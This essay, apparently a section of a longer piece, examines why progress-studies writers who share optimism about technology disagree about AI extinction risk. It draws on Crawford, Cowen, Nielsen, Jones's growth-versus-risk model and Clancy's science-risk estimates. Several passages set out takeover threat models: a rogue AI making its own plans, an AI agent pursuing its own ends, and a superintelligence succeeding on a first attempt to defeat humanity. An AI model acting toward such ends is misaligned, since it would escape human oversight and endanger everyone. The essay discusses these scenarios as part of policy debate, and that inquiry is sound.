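A pollster who wanted to fill the gap should ask about each premise separately before mentioning accelerationism, so that the label doesn't influence the answers. She should also ask whether people have heard of a made-up movement, because some respondents claim to recognise any name they are given. If 12% said they had heard of effective accelerationism and 9% said the same of the made-up movement, real awareness might be as low as 3%.

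## Why people who agree about progress disagree about AI risk

Progress studies allows a test that surveys of the public can't provide. Nearly everyone in the movement believes that technology has made life enormously better and wants more of it, yet its members disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity. If these writers are all strong technology optimists, their shared optimism can't explain the disagreement, so something else must divide them over AI.

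The movement took its name from a July 2019 article in The Atlantic by Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They defined progress as the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that has raised living standards over the past two centuries. Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019) excerpts their complaint that no broad movement was trying to understand progress or speed it up. Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019) said the new field might prove an inexact science but was worth the effort.

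A small group of blogs and institutes followed. The responses Collison lists include a new magazine called Works in Progress, a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy, and a talk by Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress. Crawford's blog has since become an institute with a yearly conference, as Crawford (2025) describes in *2025 in review*.

Collison also calls the Atlantic article a sequel, in some ways, to an earlier one that he wrote with Michael Nielsen. His two co-authors have come to very different views of AI. Cowen has "never been convinced" that it will rise up and destroy the world, according to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. Nielsen worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, then grew so worried about it that he considered changing careers or becoming an anti-AI activist, as Nielsen (2024) explains in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*

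### Crawford's questions in 2021

The disagreement predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Crawford asked effective altruists, many of whom prioritize reducing extinction risk, how exactly their views differed from those of people in progress studies. He pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both groups liked the trip and wanted to go faster if the car wouldn't crash, but the effective altruists wanted a better grip on the steering wheel first, while people in progress studies thought the car was already losing speed.

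Crawford regarded new technology as good by default, with particular dangers to watch for, and he could accept a short moratorium while scientists worked out a safety problem. He suspected that the other side would hold technology back until somebody proved it safe. He also asked whether there was any sacrifice they would refuse to make for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. He argued that if faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, giving that up would itself be close to a global catastrophe.

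In a comment on *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), Peter Hartree listed questions he thought leading figures in the two movements would answer differently, including how well people can predict the future, how to act on small probabilities of extreme outcomes, and whether anyone can do much to reduce existential risk. A person can answer these either way and still be optimistic about technology. *The Crux*, an essay prompted by Crawford's question, warned against describing the dispute as a grand philosophical clash, because opinions vary so much within each community.

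### Whether AI resembles earlier technologies

Cowen mainly compares AI to the printing press. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he writes that printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Nobody foresaw any of this, and he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He expects AI to be just as disruptive and, on balance, good.

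People survived the upheaval that followed the printing press, as they survived the starvation and pandemics that Andreessen cites. The press is a good precedent for an AI that causes upheaval, but it can't show whether AI might kill everyone.

In *Wizards and prophets of AI draft for comment*, an essay he decided not to publish as it stood, Crawford calls people who want to slow or stop AI because of the danger "prophets" and those who disagree "wizards". The prophets, he says, are generally in favour of technology, often lean libertarian, and argue intelligently. People have made cars and medicines safe and beaten droughts and bacteria because nothing in nature is as intelligent as they are. A rogue AI would be the first opponent able to make its own plans. A common reason for technology optimism is faith in human ability to overcome any challenge. Crawford concludes that the more of this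 faith someone has, the more they should worry about a machine that gains the same ability.

In The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks*, Crawford compares AI to four things. As software, it will have bugs, some of which will appear only after release. As a complex system, it may seem stable and then collapse, like a financial market. As an agent, it may pursue its own ends, like an employee who chases a bonus at the company's expense. And as a more advanced culture or species, it may treat people as European empires treated the societies they conquered, or as humans have treated other animals. The first two comparisons suggest serious accidents, while the last suggests that humanity could lose everything. Crawford thinks that how much people worry about extinction probably depends on how far-fetched they find the last comparison.

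Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage, perhaps with an engineered virus. Nobody knows of one today, but he points out that the Hiroshima bomb, which worked by bringing together two inert lumps of material, would once have seemed impossible too. He expects people to discover such recipes eventually and superintelligent AI to speed up the discovery, even if the AI never rebels.

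Nielsen suspects that professional training shapes these intuitions. He thinks many economists find extinction scenarios unconvincing because, unlike physicists and chemists, they have little feeling for how much power is hidden in matter. That would fit Cowen, an economist, and Nielsen, who trained as a physicist. But Clancy and Charles Jones, both economists, take extinction seriously enough to model it, so training can be only part of the explanation.

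Some of the dispute over whether AI resembles earlier technologies concerns facts that people can check. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responds to writers who regard AI as a normal technology. It disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that strict speed limits constrain AI progress. Someone could change their mind on either point without feeling any differently about technology in general.

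### Whether anyone can foresee the outcome

Crawford thinks the deepest disagreement is about how much anyone can know. He says the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the danger like an approaching asteroid whose path physicists can calculate. Crawford replies that AI, unlike an orbit, is neither simple nor well understood. The wizards see so many unknowns that they distrust any confident projection. Some, following the philosopher Karl Popper, think it is irrational even to put a probability on such events.

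Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also thinks gloomy predictions have a psychological cause. It is easier to describe how everything might collapse than how a changed society would hold together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the distant future.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that not knowing what will happen is no reason to think it will be safe. The word "specific" is also a problem, because small probabilities add up. If there are 50 mutually exclusive ways in which AI might end humanity, each with a probability of 0.2%, the total is 10%. Cowen could correctly reply that there are also countless ways for things to go well, but that doesn't make the total for extinction small. Agnosticism alone can't justify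 either a low estimate or a high one.

Nielsen offers reasons why a convincing extinction scenario may never appear, even if the danger is real. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A strong enough argument would lead people to prevent the disaster, and careful people hesitate to publish instructions for causing one. He admits that demanding evidence is still reasonable. The physicists who warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons brought detailed claims about which materials would split and why, and nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence.

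### Whether people can correct mistakes in time

Crawford considers safety part of progress. In The Roots of Progress' *What happened to the idea of progress?*, he argues that a safer technology is a better one, and that people see safety as opposed to progress only when they define progress too narrowly, by things like speed, cost and power. He therefore readily supports safety work on AI.

Much of the past improvement in safety came from studying disasters, such as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. People who predict an AI catastrophe think we wouldn't get that chance with AI, because a superintelligent machine's first serious attempt to defeat humanity would succeed. Crawford doubted this because even brilliant people rarely succeed at the first try. He also argued that Western empires relied on centuries of accumulated science, wealth and infrastructure to defeat other societies,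 which a new AI wouldn't have. And he thought AI was advancing gradually enough for people to have time to talk and worry about it.

Readers of the draft had good replies. One thought that an AI with internet access would start with all of human knowledge. Another expected that a failed attempt would change very little, because developers would patch the bug and carry on until a later system succeeded.

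The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports both sides. People noticed it, survived it and had a chance to learn from it, as Crawford would expect. But OpenAI paused training only briefly, roughly as the second reader predicted.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank in the same movement, wants AI to speed up science, but it does not rely on companies to correct their own mistakes and is trying to build protections that it doesn't expect the market to supply. Its collection of project proposals, *The Launch Sequence*, starts from two problems: AI's benefits may not arrive by default or soon enough, and industry has too little incentive to solve some of the risks. The collection's August 2025 introduction, *Preparing for Launch*, warns against neglecting the harms of stalled progress and advises adapting to deep uncertainty while working to reduce it. In January 2026 the institute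 invited further proposals to "prepare the world for advanced AI", offering writers $10,000 for each one it publishes.

### Whether slowing down would work

Cowen supports research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He opposes a slowdown mainly for political reasons. He thinks the unusual period of American dominance and slow technological change that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to preserve it. Like Andreessen, he thinks an American delay would help China. He wrote in 2023 that international cooperation wasn't a real option, since governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization. He also said in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

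None of these arguments shows that AI is safe. Someone could share all of Nielsen's fears and still agree with Cowen that a slowdown would fail.

Doubts about controlling technology go back at least to 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to do so through secrecy last perhaps five years. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, argues more hopefully that if AI may soon transform society, a few years in which defensive technologies develop ahead of dangerous ones could be very valuable.

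In the draft on wizards and prophets, Crawford advises proceeding with caution, "But proceed." He approves of testing before release and of thinking through a discovery's dangers before starting work on it, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt did with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

### How much risk would be worth taking

Crawford also weighs what people would lose by waiting. He points out that everyone alive will die anyway unless somebody cures ageing, which a sufficiently powerful AI might do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson says his own might be as high as 2%, and Crawford sympathises.

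One reader of Crawford's draft would rather accept a 1% risk now than wait 50 years for it to fall to 0.1%. Among people alive today, the wait would prevent 72 million expected deaths (0.9% of 8 billion), or 1.44 million per year of waiting. By that count, the reader is right if AI would save more people than that each year. Another reader said he wanted a glorious future as soon as anybody did, but would pause AI because even optimistic experts put the risk far above 1%. The two seem equally keen on the future, but they disagree about how large the risk is and how quickly it would fall.

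The Stanford economist Charles Jones models this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* a year but has a probability *d* of ending humanity in each year of use. After *T* years, consumption is e^(*gT*) times as high as before, and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*dT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so *T* measures how much people use AI rather than calendar time.

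The model also needs a value of life, *v*, which is what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as the expected loss is no greater than the extra growth:

*d* × *v* ≤ *g*

People who become richer have more to lose, so *v* rises and at some point it is time to stop. How quickly that happens depends on how much people value extra consumption. Jones first tries log utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of life then rises by *g* for each year of AI use and reaches *v* + *gT*. Setting *d* × (*v* + *gT*) equal to *g* gives the best running time:

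*T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*

If growth is 10% a year, the risk of extinction is 1% a year and *v* is 6, then *T* = 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the chance of extinction over the whole period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If the risk is 2% a year, *T* = 50 − 60 = −10 years. Running time can't be negative, so the best choice is not to use AI at all. Jones's published results are the same in both cases.

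Two people could therefore agree about growth, the value of life and how to make the decision, yet the one who thinks the risk is 1% would run AI for 40 years and the one who thinks it is 2% would ban it. Jones says both percentages are "completely made up", and nobody can currently tell which is more accurate. Optimism about growth, *g* in the model, also matters because it raises the level of risk worth accepting, though it doesn't reduce the risk itself. Someone who expects AI to add only 5% a year would refuse even the 1% risk.

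Log utility also has the strange consequence that a lower annual risk from AI makes it optimal to accept a higher total risk. If the risk falls to 0.5% a year, the best running time rises to 140 years and the total chance of extinction rises to 50%. This happens because people always gain as much from the next doubling as they did from the last.

The answer changes a great deal if extra consumption loses value faster. Economists measure how fast it loses value with γ (gamma), which is 1 for log utility. When γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much to well-being as the one before. The table gives Jones's results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

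| γ | Best running time | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, a typical American today scores 6. Unlimited wealth would raise that score only to 7, while extinction would reduce it to 0.

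The same equations imply that rich people should be more cautious than poor ones. With γ at 2, an average American should refuse to start if the risk is above about 1.7% a year. Someone who consumes ten times as much has a *v* of 69 and should refuse if it is above about 0.15%. By this reasoning, wealthy technology investors should be among the most careful people. Those who want to go faster probably think the risk is tiny or expect to gain something other than wealth.

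Longer life could be that gain. In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble at the start and calculates the highest risk worth accepting. With γ at 2, growth of 10% a year justifies a risk of 4.9%, and even instant, infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. An optimist who expects AI to cure enough diseases to halve the death rate can therefore accept about six times as much risk as one who expects only the growth.

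Caring more about future generations can either lower or raise the extinction risk that seems acceptable. When Jones gives the distant future much more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. This second result assumes that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, because only extinction rules out any future generations.

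The model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause. The August 2025 version, which corrects an error in the original code, shows that a temporary pause is the best decision in some cases. Jones published the final version of his own paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

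### Whether faster science is worth the danger

Clancy asks a similar question about science as a whole. He is a useful case because he writes a newsletter in the spirit of progress studies and did this research as a fellow at Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. His preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. He then considers whether speeding up science would still be justified if it also helped terrorists design deadly viruses.

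His study covers biological dangers but not unaligned AI, partly because companies outside the academic system drive progress in AI. He finds that, if there is no risk of ending civilisation, faster science is worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of the population each year, which is 12 million people at today's population. The best forecasts he could find are well below that.

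Extinction makes the answer much less certain. Clancy uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest that Karger and colleagues describe. The median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the median specialist put it at 10.25%. The gap is much wider for extinction, where Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

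If the specialists are right, one version of the model implies that science should not be sped up if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present well-being. If the superforecasters are right, the same conclusion requires the future to be worth at least 14,000 years of it, by simple proportion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The 70-fold return, the part of the calculation that a technology optimist would care about most, is the same in both cases.

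Clancy also describes arguments that faster progress could make people safer. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that richer societies spend more on protecting themselves, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period even if it makes each year riskier. For example, 50 years at a 1% yearly risk carry a total risk of about 39%, while 20 years at 1.5% carry about 26%. But faster progress can also bring technologies in the wrong order. If better-funded biology produces new weapons before AI produces the defences, Clancy writes, the people who paid for it may have caused deaths that a slower pace would have prevented. Supporters of progress can accept his whole framework and still disagree about whether speed is more likely to reduce the danger or increase it.

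### The limits of the test

Progress studies is a small, self-selected movement of writers, so it is not a representative sample of technology optimists. Its best-known members argue in public and have spent far more time on AI risk than most people who view technology favorably. Members who have never written about AI may hold quite different views, and nobody appears to have surveyed them.

Disagreement within the movement also doesn't show that optimism is unrelated to concern among the public, because people in the movement tend to be optimistic. To find out how much optimism matters, a researcher would also need to study people who have little of it.

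The writers have also influenced one another. Trey Causey asked in *All of Trey Causey's Comments + Replies* whether progress studies had become too closely associated with effective altruism and the rationalist community. Crawford answered that it overlapped with them but had its own identity. He had become interested in progress before he knew anything about effective altruism, and the groups found each other later. Some members may worry about AI because of people they met this way, and the movement might have divided differently over AI if it had grown up elsewhere.

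Nobody has measured how optimistic these writers are, so they may be less alike than the test assumes. Nielsen calls himself an optimist, but he writes that over the past few years he has come to feel uneasy about all his technical projects, and that science and technology itself now seems to him the fundamental threat. He says he would probably leave that worry to future generations if AI were not on the horizon. His fear of AI seems to have lowered his opinion of technology in general, whereas the claim about optimists assumes that people's opinion of technology shapes their view of AI.
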